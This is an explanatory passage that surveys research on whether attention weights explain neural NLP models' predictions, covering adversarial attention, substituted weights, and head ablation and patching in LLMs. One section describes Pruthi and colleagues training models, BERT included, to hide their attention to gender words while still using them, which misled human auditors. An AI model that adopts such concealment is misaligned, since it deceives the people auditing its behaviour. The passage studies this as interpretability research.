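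Substitute attention weights are easy to find for a classifier with two labels because only one number has to stay the same to preserve the prediction. The weights must also sum to one, so for a 19-word sentence there are at least 17 independent directions in which they can change without affecting the prediction. Brunner and colleagues' proof required long texts because it kept every entry of the averaged vector the same.

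The correlations do not show the diabetes exception. Summaries classified as diabetic had a lower gradient τ (0.38) than the others (0.47). These summaries average almost 1,900 words, so the order of a few decisive words barely affects τ, which is another reason not to rely on the correlations alone.

Recurrent encoders tend to produce texts like the first one in the table. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how closely an LSTM's hidden vectors align with their mean. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine of the angle between each vector and the mean, so it is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. A cosine of 0.69 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so the hidden vectors are still far from identical.

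Mohankumar and colleagues then trained new LSTMs with a penalty for high conicity. On IMDB, conicity dropped to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the weights now affected the predictions more, and the weights correlated better with gradient scores. Since reducing the similarity of the hidden vectors made the weights matter more, this is good evidence that the similarity is part of the reason they matter less in ordinary LSTMs. It doesn't make the heatmaps of those ordinary LSTMs any more reliable.

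They also found that ordinary LSTMs put a lot of attention weight on punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. This may be because the vector at a full stop also reflects the words around it.

### Removing the largest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, a lower standard than identifying important words. To test a vector, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one and ran the final layer again. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the largest would give 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would shrink towards zero, which never happened during training.

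Serrano and Smith's models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings that went with IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the word-level models, a single attention layer averages over all the words. In the sentence-level models, one layer averages over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences, and they tested only the second layer. They trained three versions of each design. One had a recurrent encoder, which mixes information from the whole sequence, one had a convolutional encoder, which mixes only close neighbours, and one had no encoder.

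The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed when the largest attention weight was removed. The figures in brackets are for removing a different weight, chosen at random.

| Model | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, recurrent | 9.2 (1.8) | 14.4 (3.6) | 10.3 (5.4) | 10.4 (3.4) |
| Sentences, convolutional | 4.5 (3.3) | 18.1 (6.0) | 17.5 (9.8) | 14.4 (7.3) |
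| Sentences, no encoder | 20.7 (6.2) | 41.4 (9.9) | 39.6 (19.8) | 26.4 (13.6) |
| Words, recurrent | 9.3 (0.6) | 14.6 (0.2) | 7.9 (1.1) | 8.3 (0.6) |
| Words, convolutional | 7.2 (1.2) | 17.5 (0.5) | 8.1 (2.9) | 12.9 (1.5) |
| Words, no encoder | 6.5 (1.8) | 27.9 (0.6) | 27.3 (4.1) | 15.5 (2.7) |

Removing the largest attention weight changed more decisions than removing a random one in all 24 models, so the weights carry information about importance. But most decisions stayed the same without the largest weight. In the recurrent sentence-level models, 86 to 91% were unchanged, even though these models usually average over at most ten sentences.

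Redundancy is a likely reason that removing a sentence can leave the model's decision unchanged. If three sentences in a question are clearly about sport, the model can still choose "Sports" after any one of them is removed. As with redundant hidden units, an unchanged decision is weak evidence that the removed sentence played no part.

### Rankings that change the decision sooner

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith kept removing vectors, in order of attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally they would have compared the result with the smallest set that changes the decision, but a text of 100 words has more than $10^{30}$ possible sets. They compared attention with three other rankings instead:

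- a random order
- the derivative of the model's confidence in its chosen label with respect to each attention weight, largest first
- that derivative multiplied by the attention weight

Attention often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in each of the 16 models with an encoder, the derivative ranking needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In ten of those models, it needed fewer on more than half of the texts. Multiplying the derivative by the weight often did slightly better. Serrano and Smith don't claim that either alternative finds the smallest set. Finding a smaller set than attention did is enough to show that the attention ranking is not the best one.

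The attention ranking ignores whether an input pushes the model towards or away from its prediction. Suppose a model gives a restaurant five stars despite a heavily weighted sentence about slow service. Removing that sentence would make the model more confident in five stars, yet the attention ranking puts it at the top. Its derivative is negative, so the derivative ranking puts it near the bottom. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they measured importance only for the label the model chose, and that large weights might identify vectors that push towards another label. But someone who asks why the model chose five stars needs to know which sentences supported that choice.

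The derivative ranking's advantage comes mainly from texts where several removals are needed to change the decision. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only its top choice changed fewer decisions than removing the largest attention weight. Removing the combined ranking's top choice changed more decisions than removing the largest attention weight in all 24. In the word-level convolutional model for Amazon reviews, removing the combined ranking's top choice changed 35.4% of decisions, compared with 8.1% for the largest attention weight.

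In many recurrent word-level models, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large share of the vectors before the decision changed, whichever ranking they used. Their conclusion that the vectors with large weights were often not the reason for the decision is too strong. Once those vectors are removed, rescaling can turn a weight of 0.001 into 0.5. The unchanged decision shows that the vectors with small weights contain enough information to support it, but not that they supported it in the original run, when the vectors with large weights probably made up most of the average.

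### What the encoder changes

The number of removals needed to change a decision depends strongly on the encoder. Word-level models with a convolutional encoder needed far fewer than recurrent ones, and those with no encoder needed fewer still. For Amazon reviews and no encoder, each of the four rankings changed the decision within the first half of the words for at least 87% of texts. Without an encoder, attention also ranked words about as well as the derivative did, or better, although the combined ranking often needed fewer removals than either.

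A recurrent encoder can copy evidence from one position to many others. If a long review contains the word "dreadful", an LSTM may add negative sentiment to the vectors at dozens of positions. Removing the vector at "dreadful" then leaves the other copies in place. A convolutional encoder can spread the evidence only to nearby words. With no encoder, the evidence stays at "dreadful" and is lost when that vector is removed. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between attention weights and gradients when they used the averaging encoder.

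Models without an encoder are easier to disturb in general, so the percentages in the table of removals are weaker evidence for this explanation than they look. On Amazon reviews, dropping the encoder from the sentence-level model raised the percentage for the largest weight from 10.3% to 39.6%, but it also raised the percentage for a random weight from 5.4% to 19.8%. With or without the encoder, the largest weight was about twice as effective as a random one on Amazon and about four times as effective on IMDB. Attention also catches up with the derivative ranking, which is better evidence that the weights themselves become more informative.

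Word-level models without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder.

### Words, vectors and tasks

The correlations in *Attention is not Explanation* test the claim that most readers take from a heatmap, that the dark words are the important ones. One defence of attention is that the weights might rank the encoder's hidden vectors well even if those vectors no longer correspond to single words. Serrano and Smith weaken this defence, because they judged the weights only as a ranking of vectors and still found better rankings. Jain and Wallace's experiments with shuffled and substituted weights fall between these two tests, because they changed the weights on the vectors but drew a conclusion about heatmaps over words.

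Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they tested only classifiers. They note that checking whether the model's decision changes would be too crude a measure for translation or text generation, where almost any disturbance might change the next word. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that they also left out translation, and neither study covers the multi-head self-attention of transformers.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, repeated the shuffling test on a wider range of tasks, using recurrent models. The table shows some of the results.

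| Task | Original score | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 83.4 | −1.7 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −5.1 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | −7.8 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −29.7 |

Shuffling the attention weights reduced the inference model's accuracy to about 35%, roughly what guessing among three labels would give, and nearly eliminated the translation score. To answer "Where is Sandra?", a model has to find the sentence about Sandra, and it uses the attention weights to select it. A sentiment classifier may not need to select anything. When Vashishth and colleagues trained a film-review classifier with equal weights on all positions, its accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. Their better argument is that the task hardly needs the weights. They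 also argue that the weights in such a classifier are really a gate and shouldn't count as attention, but a gate can also determine a decision.

The most discouraging results of 2019 therefore come from tasks where attention contributes least, but the problem isn't limited to those tasks. In every dataset, including those for inference and question answering, Jain and Wallace found texts for which very different weights gave almost the same output. Both findings can be true, because shuffling the weights tries typical rearrangements, while Jain and Wallace's search for different weights can find unusual ones.

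*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares large language models to examine whether an open model can be used to explain a closed one, and reports a similar result. Average attention scores agreed closely from model to model, with $r^2$ between 0.75 and 0.98, but scores based on erasing parts of the input agreed much less. Two models can therefore attend to the same words while their answers depend on different ones. Scores from attention rollout were also almost unrelated to scores from simply averaging the heads, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054, so two researchers could draw very different heatmaps from the same attention weights.

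## Whether a different attention map with the same prediction refutes the first

The substituted weights in *Attention is not Explanation* support an argument with two premises:

1. If an attention map faithfully explains a prediction, very different weights should not produce the same prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights do produce the same prediction.

It follows that the attention map does not faithfully explain the prediction for those texts. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

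The first premise requires an explanation to be exclusive. Jain and Wallace find this intuitive, since moving attention to very different words ought to change the output. The second premise could mean either that someone can write different attention weights into a trained model, or that a trained model can compute different weights by itself and still make the same predictions. Much of the dispute depends on which meaning is intended.

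### Why alternatives are easy to find

In Jain and Wallace's two-label classifiers, the prediction depends only on $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, the weighted sum of the positions' scores $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose someone changes each weight $\alpha_t$ by an amount $\delta_t$. The weights still sum to one and the prediction stays the same if

$$\sum_t \delta_t = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \delta_t s_t = 0$$

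For a text of $T$ tokens, these are two linear equations in $T$ unknowns, so the weights can change in $T-2$ independent directions. (If all the scores are equal, the second equation follows from the first and there are $T-1$ directions.) Small enough steps in these directions also keep the weights non-negative. An IMDB review of average length has 179 tokens, so its weights can change in 177 independent directions.

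Each additional number held fixed removes one direction in which the attention weights can change. With $K$ labels, the prediction depends on $K-1$ differences between label scores, which leaves $T-K$ directions. Fixing all $d$ entries of the averaged vector leaves $T-d-1$ directions, the count used in Brunner and colleagues' proof. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* gives the matching condition that alternative weights exist whenever $T > d+1$.

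Counting directions doesn't show how far the weights can move. The two made-up texts from the discussion of the diabetes summaries both have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In the text with scores of 6, −2 and −2, the only free direction moves weight between the second and third positions. The first position keeps its 0.5 in every alternative, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.11. In the text with scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, putting all the weight on the second position changes the probability by only 0.003 but gives a divergence of 0.38. Almost any text has some alternative, so the distance is the informative part of Jain and Wallace's result.

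### Whether an explanation has to be exclusive

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. For example, a film review may contain several complaints, each sufficient for a negative verdict. If a classifier puts most of its attention weight on the first complaint, that it could have reached the same verdict from the second does not show that it ignored the first.

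Jain and Wallace had admitted that a prediction may have several valid explanations, but maintained that the model should then highlight all of them. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk looking back on the dispute, Jain's side accepts that a prediction can have several valid causes and asks whether attention reveals which one the model used. In these classifiers attention reveals this only partly, because each position contributes $\alpha_t s_t$ to the sum and the map shows only $\alpha_t$.

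The objection is also less convincing for the review in which "was" could replace "waste", since "was" is not a second complaint. The substitution probably worked because the LSTM had copied the negative sentiment into the vector at "was". Both maps would then mark positions that contain the same evidence, and neither would reliably identify the word it came from. The alternative map is therefore a stronger objection to reading attention as a map of words than as a map of positions.

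A stricter definition of explanation supports the first premise. According to *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, a factor explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. But the paper adds that such claims need a measure of similarity between cases, because "without it" normally refers to an otherwise similar case. Jain and Wallace searched for weights as far from the originals as possible, and finding one very different set that gives the same prediction doesn't show that the prediction would survive an ordinary change. Their shuffling experiment is fairer because it tries typical rearrangements. Requiring that no other weights give the same prediction seems too strict, but it is reasonable to expect typical changes to affect the prediction, and for many texts in their experiments they hardly did.

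*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* tries to give each output a single attention map by replacing the weights with a projection that is the same for all weights producing that output. The paper wrongly claims that the projected weights are never negative. For three words with values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. When each word has a single value like this, the projected weights always form a straight line when plotted against the values. They depend on the original weights only through the weighted average of the values, so the projection makes the map unique by discarding most of the information in the original.

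### Weights that no trained model produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the second premise. They write that the attention distribution "is not a primitive", meaning that a component trained together with the rest of the model computes the weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

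Jain's side agrees that the trained component is the right thing to study, but asks why researchers then present heatmaps of a handful of examples. Anyone who publishes such heatmaps should have an answer, but the question doesn't support the original argument. Editing the weights is a legitimate way to test what the output depends on, but the edited weights are not a rival explanation of the original run, because the model did not use them in that run.

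*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a more extreme version of the objection, which it attributes to Christopher Grimsley and colleagues. On this view, a causal explanation requires changing attention while keeping every other variable fixed, which is impossible in a neural network. This goes too far for these classifiers. Jain and Wallace did keep the hidden vectors fixed, and the quantities computed after the attention layer should change, because they are effects of the attention weights.

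### Equal weights and different starting points

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests, which they ran on six of Jain and Wallace's two-label datasets. In the first, they checked whether the task needs attention by retraining each LSTM classifier with equal attention weights on every position and comparing F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds).

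| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or not | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention "is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop the two news datasets, keeping SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace had found the weakest agreement between attention and gradients on one of the dropped datasets, 20 Newsgroups.

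Training a model with equal attention weights is a better test of whether a task needs attention than of whether an already trained model depends on it. Vashishth and colleagues trained an IMDB classifier with equal weights, and it did almost as well as usual. But when they gave equal weights to a classifier already trained with attention, it lost 6.3 points of accuracy. A model can therefore depend on its attention weights even if a differently trained model would do nearly as well without them.

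For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models from different random starting values, to see how much attention maps vary when no one tries to change them. The maps stayed similar to the original model's on SST, but varied widely for discharge summaries without diabetes. It is therefore less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different alternative maps for those summaries.

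The same variation could also count against attention, as Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge. If retraining changes the map but not the predictions, the map can't be faithful under the model assumption, which says that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. But retraining may well change the reasoning too. The variation is a useful baseline for judging an adversary, but it can't show by itself whether attention is faithful.

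### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

The third test responds directly to the complaint about edited weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the base model $b$ while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions, and the second rewards divergence between the attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ gives more emphasis to this divergence. The adversary must use one set of parameters for every text, so it has much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

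The table shows the best-performing adversaries whose weights differed from the base model's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of more than 0.4, where the maximum is 0.69.

| Dataset | Base model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | Difference in predictions | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
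| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the difference in predictions against the divergence of the attention weights. A steep early rise would mean that the weights are hard to change without changing the predictions. Most of their curves rise slowly at first, which they concede supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They maintain that Jain and Wallace's separate searches considerably exaggerate the effect. By their own results, the exaggeration looks modest for IMDB. With a larger $\lambda$, the divergence reached 0.615 and the adversary still had an F1 of 0.905.

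The results for diabetes were different. Raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, and the curve for diabetic summaries was the only one that rose steeply at first. This agrees with the exception Jain and Wallace reported, and with the arithmetic above for a text with one decisive position.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the experiments comparing attention with gradients and deletions convincing. They accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement for explanations of how a model as a whole connects inputs to outputs, but reject it for explanations that only have to be plausible rationales. They also write that the adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

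### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In the fourth test, a small network processes each word without access to its neighbours, then averages the results using attention weights from elsewhere. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
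| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The base LSTM's weights worked better than those the small network learned. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the datasets, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words that an adversary cannot easily imitate.

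The drop from 0.753 to 0.503 on diabetes is not a clean comparison, because the adversary was also a weaker classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. The IMDB result is more convincing. That adversary scored 0.905, almost the same as the base model, but the small network scored only 0.700 when given its weights.

Even so, the test measures how useful a map's weights are when applied to words alone, not whether the map is faithful. Suppose the adversarial LSTM copies the sentiment of "dreadful" to the vector at "was" and then puts its weight there. Its map correctly shows which vector it used, but is useless to a network that receives only the word "was". The base LSTM's weights may also have an unfair advantage, because the LSTM computes them after reading the whole text. By emphasising positive words in some reviews and negative words in others, it can pass on part of its own prediction through the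 weights.

Anaemia is the outlier because the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words make the useful weights hard to replace, and that this kept the adversary closer to the base model. The divergence was about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. They also point to the large share of positive examples. Labelling every test summary "chronic" would give an F1 of about 0.78, so the scores have less room to differ. Both suggestions are reasonable, but Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test them separately.

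### Hiding attention to words the model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also trained models to produce misleading weights, but with a more practical goal. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and penalised the model for attending to them. If $a$ is the total attention weight on these words, the penalty is

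$$-\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is 4.6 when $a$ is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and only 0.01 when it is 0.01.

In their main task, the model had to decide from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, to encourage models to use gender. In a second task, the label was the person's gender, which they assigned from the pronouns alone. In a third, they added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review. The table gives accuracy for $\lambda = 0.1$ and, in brackets, the percentage of attention on the impermissible words. For BERT, this is the largest percentage in any head.

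| Task and model | Words removed | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3) | 96.4 (0.08) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 (99.7) | 97.1 (under 0.001) |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3 | 100 (96.8) | 100 (under 0.000001) |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7) | 60.6 (0.04) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 (96.2) | 90.7 (under 0.01) |

This is clearest in the gender task, where the LSTM was right 63.3% of the time without pronouns. A model that is penalised for attending to pronouns but still has perfect accuracy must therefore be using them. The sentiment LSTM is an exception, because penalising its attention to the review also greatly reduced its accuracy.

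The LSTMs could use the pronouns while giving them little attention because information moves between positions before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weight on the pronouns to zero, the LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. In the same test, accuracy fell to about 50% for a model with no encoder, which can't move information between positions. Training had instead made that model's pronoun vectors much longer, so even a tiny attention weight had a large effect.

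They then showed biographies with highlighted words to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. Each student saw 50 examples from each of three models, which all used gender and were about 96% accurate. After each set, the students rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions.

| Attention weights | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlights |
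|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised | 0% | 2.67 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's method usually put all the weight on one uninformative word, which the students found unconvincing. The penalised model's maps left out only the gender words and still highlighted words like "medicine", so they seemed almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Three readers is a small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and nothing in the maps could have revealed the bias to them.

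These models compute their misleading maps themselves, so the objection that no model produced the weights doesn't apply here. The experiment shows that an auditor can't rely on an attention map without knowing what the developers trained the model to do, though it doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." in the biography and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test of gender bias.

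### Where attention does necessary work

Vashishth and colleagues argue that whether a different attention map refutes the first depends on the task. In addition to shuffling the attention weights, they asked annotators whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the model was correct and the words were relevant for 79.5% of film reviews and 97% of simple questions about a passage. After shuffling, the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, usually with the most attention on irrelevant words, but answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The annotators' judgements measure how plausible the weights look as an explanation, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence that the question-answering model depends on its weights.

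However, a task can need attention without needing the particular map that people would find natural, so the map may not be trustworthy. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to reverse a sequence of symbols, so they knew which input symbol determined each output symbol. An ordinary model put 94.1% of its attention on the right symbol and had perfect accuracy, while a model with equal attention weights was only 88.1% accurate. When training penalised attention to the right symbol, that attention fell to 0.01% and accuracy was still 99.8%. In English–German translation, the same penalty had a larger effect, lowering the score from 24.4 to 20.6, but equal weights scored only 18.5.

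Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in BERT, one layer after another, and performance fell substantially even on single-text classification. Their argument that attention in a classifier is only a gate does not apply to self-attention, where each position computes its own weights over the others.

### Which measure attention should agree with

Bastings and Filippova think the debate neglects the simpler question of why a developer would use attention rather than saliency methods. Most of the papers are about which input words matter to a prediction, and their implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods address this directly because they follow the computation from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe one step in the middle, when the representation of each word may already contain information from other words. Bastings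 and Filippova find it odd to judge attention by comparing it with gradients when the developer could use the gradients themselves, which take one line of code. Even for translation, where researchers first drew attention maps, they cite a study in which saliency gave better word alignments.

This seems right as a point about goals, but it doesn't show that any given saliency method is accurate. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, and they acknowledge that some are unreliable and that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

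Different attribution methods also disagree with one another. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a review in which two attention-based scores rank the word "popular" highest and no other method does. They also cite Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among explanation methods and concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test unless someone knows the right answer. This weakens Jain and Wallace's correlations as evidence against attention, but not their experiments with substituted weights.

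Lopardo and colleagues work out why the methods differ in a transformer-like classifier with one layer. For a single head with query $q$, where word $t$ has score $s_t$ and the output is the weighted average $\bar{s}$, the gradient with respect to the word's input vector is

$$\alpha_t \left[\, u + \frac{s_t - \bar{s}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, r \,\right]$$

The vector $u$ describes how changing the word's vector changes its score, and $r$ describes how that same change affects the match between the word's key and the query. The attention weight multiplies everything else in the formula, so we should expect some correlation between attention and gradients. But the other terms can differ from word to word, and an attention map doesn't show them.

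They also analyse LIME, a method that deletes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, its score for a word is roughly

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_h s_h)$$

where $\alpha_h$ and $s_h$ are the weight and score of the marker that replaces deleted words. Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 2 and −3, and the marker's score is zero. The attention map is darkest at the first word, but LIME gives the words 0, 0.9 and −0.9. The first word has no effect, and the other two cancel out. These formulas apply to a model with one layer and no feedforward network, so they explain why the methods can disagree without predicting how much they will disagree in a large model.

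### Why one score per word may not be enough

Many attribution methods assume, openly or not, that a model's output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from each word. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position information cannot compute such a sum, except in trivial cases. The proof uses a text that repeats one word. In a sum, "perfect perfect" should score twice as far above the baseline as "perfect". But attention weights sum to one, and the average of two identical vectors is the same vector, so the transformer gives both texts the same output, however many layers it has.

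Real transformers have position information, which in principle lets them count repetitions. To test whether they learn to do this, Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, a smaller version of BERT, and GPT-2 on artificial reviews whose correct scores were the sums of their words' scores. Repeating "perfect" hardly changed the transformers' outputs, although simple feedforward networks learned the pattern.

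They propose giving each word two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. The model's output, measured as log odds, is then approximately

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

For example, let "perfect" have a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "the" a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Alone, "the" gives a mildly positive output of 1. Adding "the" to "perfect" lowers the output from 3 to 2.76, because "the" takes some of the weight from "perfect". A single number for "the" therefore cannot describe both effects.

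When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this model predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. In a deletion test on IMDB, a single score derived from the model's two scores for each word did no better than SHAP, an older method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Both did far better than gradients or integrated gradients. One score per word can therefore be enough to rank words, even if it can't predict exactly how the output will change.

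Attention weights resemble the importance scores and leave out the values, so a map of them is incomplete. But leave-one-out scores also give only one number per word, so a mismatch between the two does not show that the attention weights are wrong.

### What would settle the disagreement

Jain and Wallace would count attention as an explanation if it consistently agreed with other measures of importance and if different weights produced correspondingly different predictions. They admit that the required strength of agreement is subjective. Without a threshold, the first condition can't settle much, and their case depends on the second.

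Wiegreffe and Pinter would want a trained adversary that makes the same predictions with very different attention weights, on a task that needs attention. The weights should differ by more than retraining alone would produce, and should guide the simpler model as well as the originals do. The anaemia adversary comes close to this standard. Its F1 equals the base model's, its weights diverge from the base model's by 0.58 out of a possible 0.69, and they guide the simpler model just as well. The result comes from a single dataset with an unusual balance of labels, but it deserves more discussion than the footnote Wiegreffe and Pinter give it.

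Pruthi and colleagues' results imply that an auditor who distrusts the developer cannot rely on any attention map, however well it performs in these tests. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer has no reason to prefer even a faithful attention map unless it is better than saliency methods.

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that researchers have no ground truth for faithfulness and must justify the criteria they choose. The two had also worked together on a different design, which uses attention to select some words and then classifies the text from those words alone. The words left out cannot affect the classification, even if other attention weights might have produced the same answer. The design does not explain why the first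 step selected those words.

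## Attention patterns and interventions in large language models

The classifiers in the 2019 tests produced one attention map per text, followed by only a final layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. Each time it writes a token, every head computes new weights over the text so far, and whatever an early head adds passes through many later layers before it affects the next word. There is no single map to accept or reject as the explanation, so researchers tend to ask what a particular head contributes to a particular prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes attention pictures as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on heads.

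### Ablating and patching one head

Suppose a model has read "The key to the cabinets", and a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the information that "key" is singular. The researcher first picks a quantity to measure, commonly the difference between two logits, which are the model's scores for possible next tokens before the final softmax. Here it is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". A difference of 3 makes "is" about 20 times as likely as "are".

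The researcher runs the model once unchanged, then runs it again on the same text, but replaces the head's output at the last position and lets the later layers recompute. In zero ablation, the replacement is a vector of zeros. In mean ablation, it is the head's average output over many texts. In activation patching, it is the head's output on a contrasting text, such as "The keys to the cabinets". The table gives made-up contributions to the logit difference.

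| Head's output | Rest of the model | This head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Zero ablation | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean ablation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Patched from "The keys to the cabinets" | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Ablation shows that the preference for "is" partly depends on this head. Patching is more informative because it reverses the preference, which is expected if the head's output carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. In a real model the second column would not stay at 1.0, because the change would alter the outputs of later layers. A researcher can also patch only the attention weights, keeping the value vectors fixed, to test the effect of the weights that an attention map displays.

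In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use both ablation and patching because either can mislead on its own. Ablating a head may remove an effect merely by disrupting the model, and patching a head may change the answer even if other components would preserve the effect without it. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, long strings of the symbols B and C, and measured how its preference between two unrelated words shifted with the number of each symbol. When the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, and patching that head reproduced nearly all of it. When the Cs came first, ablating twelve heads removed only 66%.

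They also chose eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes/no answers. They then ablated these heads while the model judged which of two claims had more reports supporting it, such as whether an item was open or closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads chosen with symbol prompts therefore also matter for ordinary sentences.

### A causal test of the gender example

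Vig's 2019 picture of "She" and "nurse" did not show whether the head affected what GPT-2 wrote. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, tested this with mediation analysis, a method from statistics. If a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients may take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and a head's attention weights to the aspirin.

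One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suits the nurse, and "was screaming" suits the farmer. They measured

$$y = \frac{P(\text{was screaming})}{P(\text{was caring})}$$

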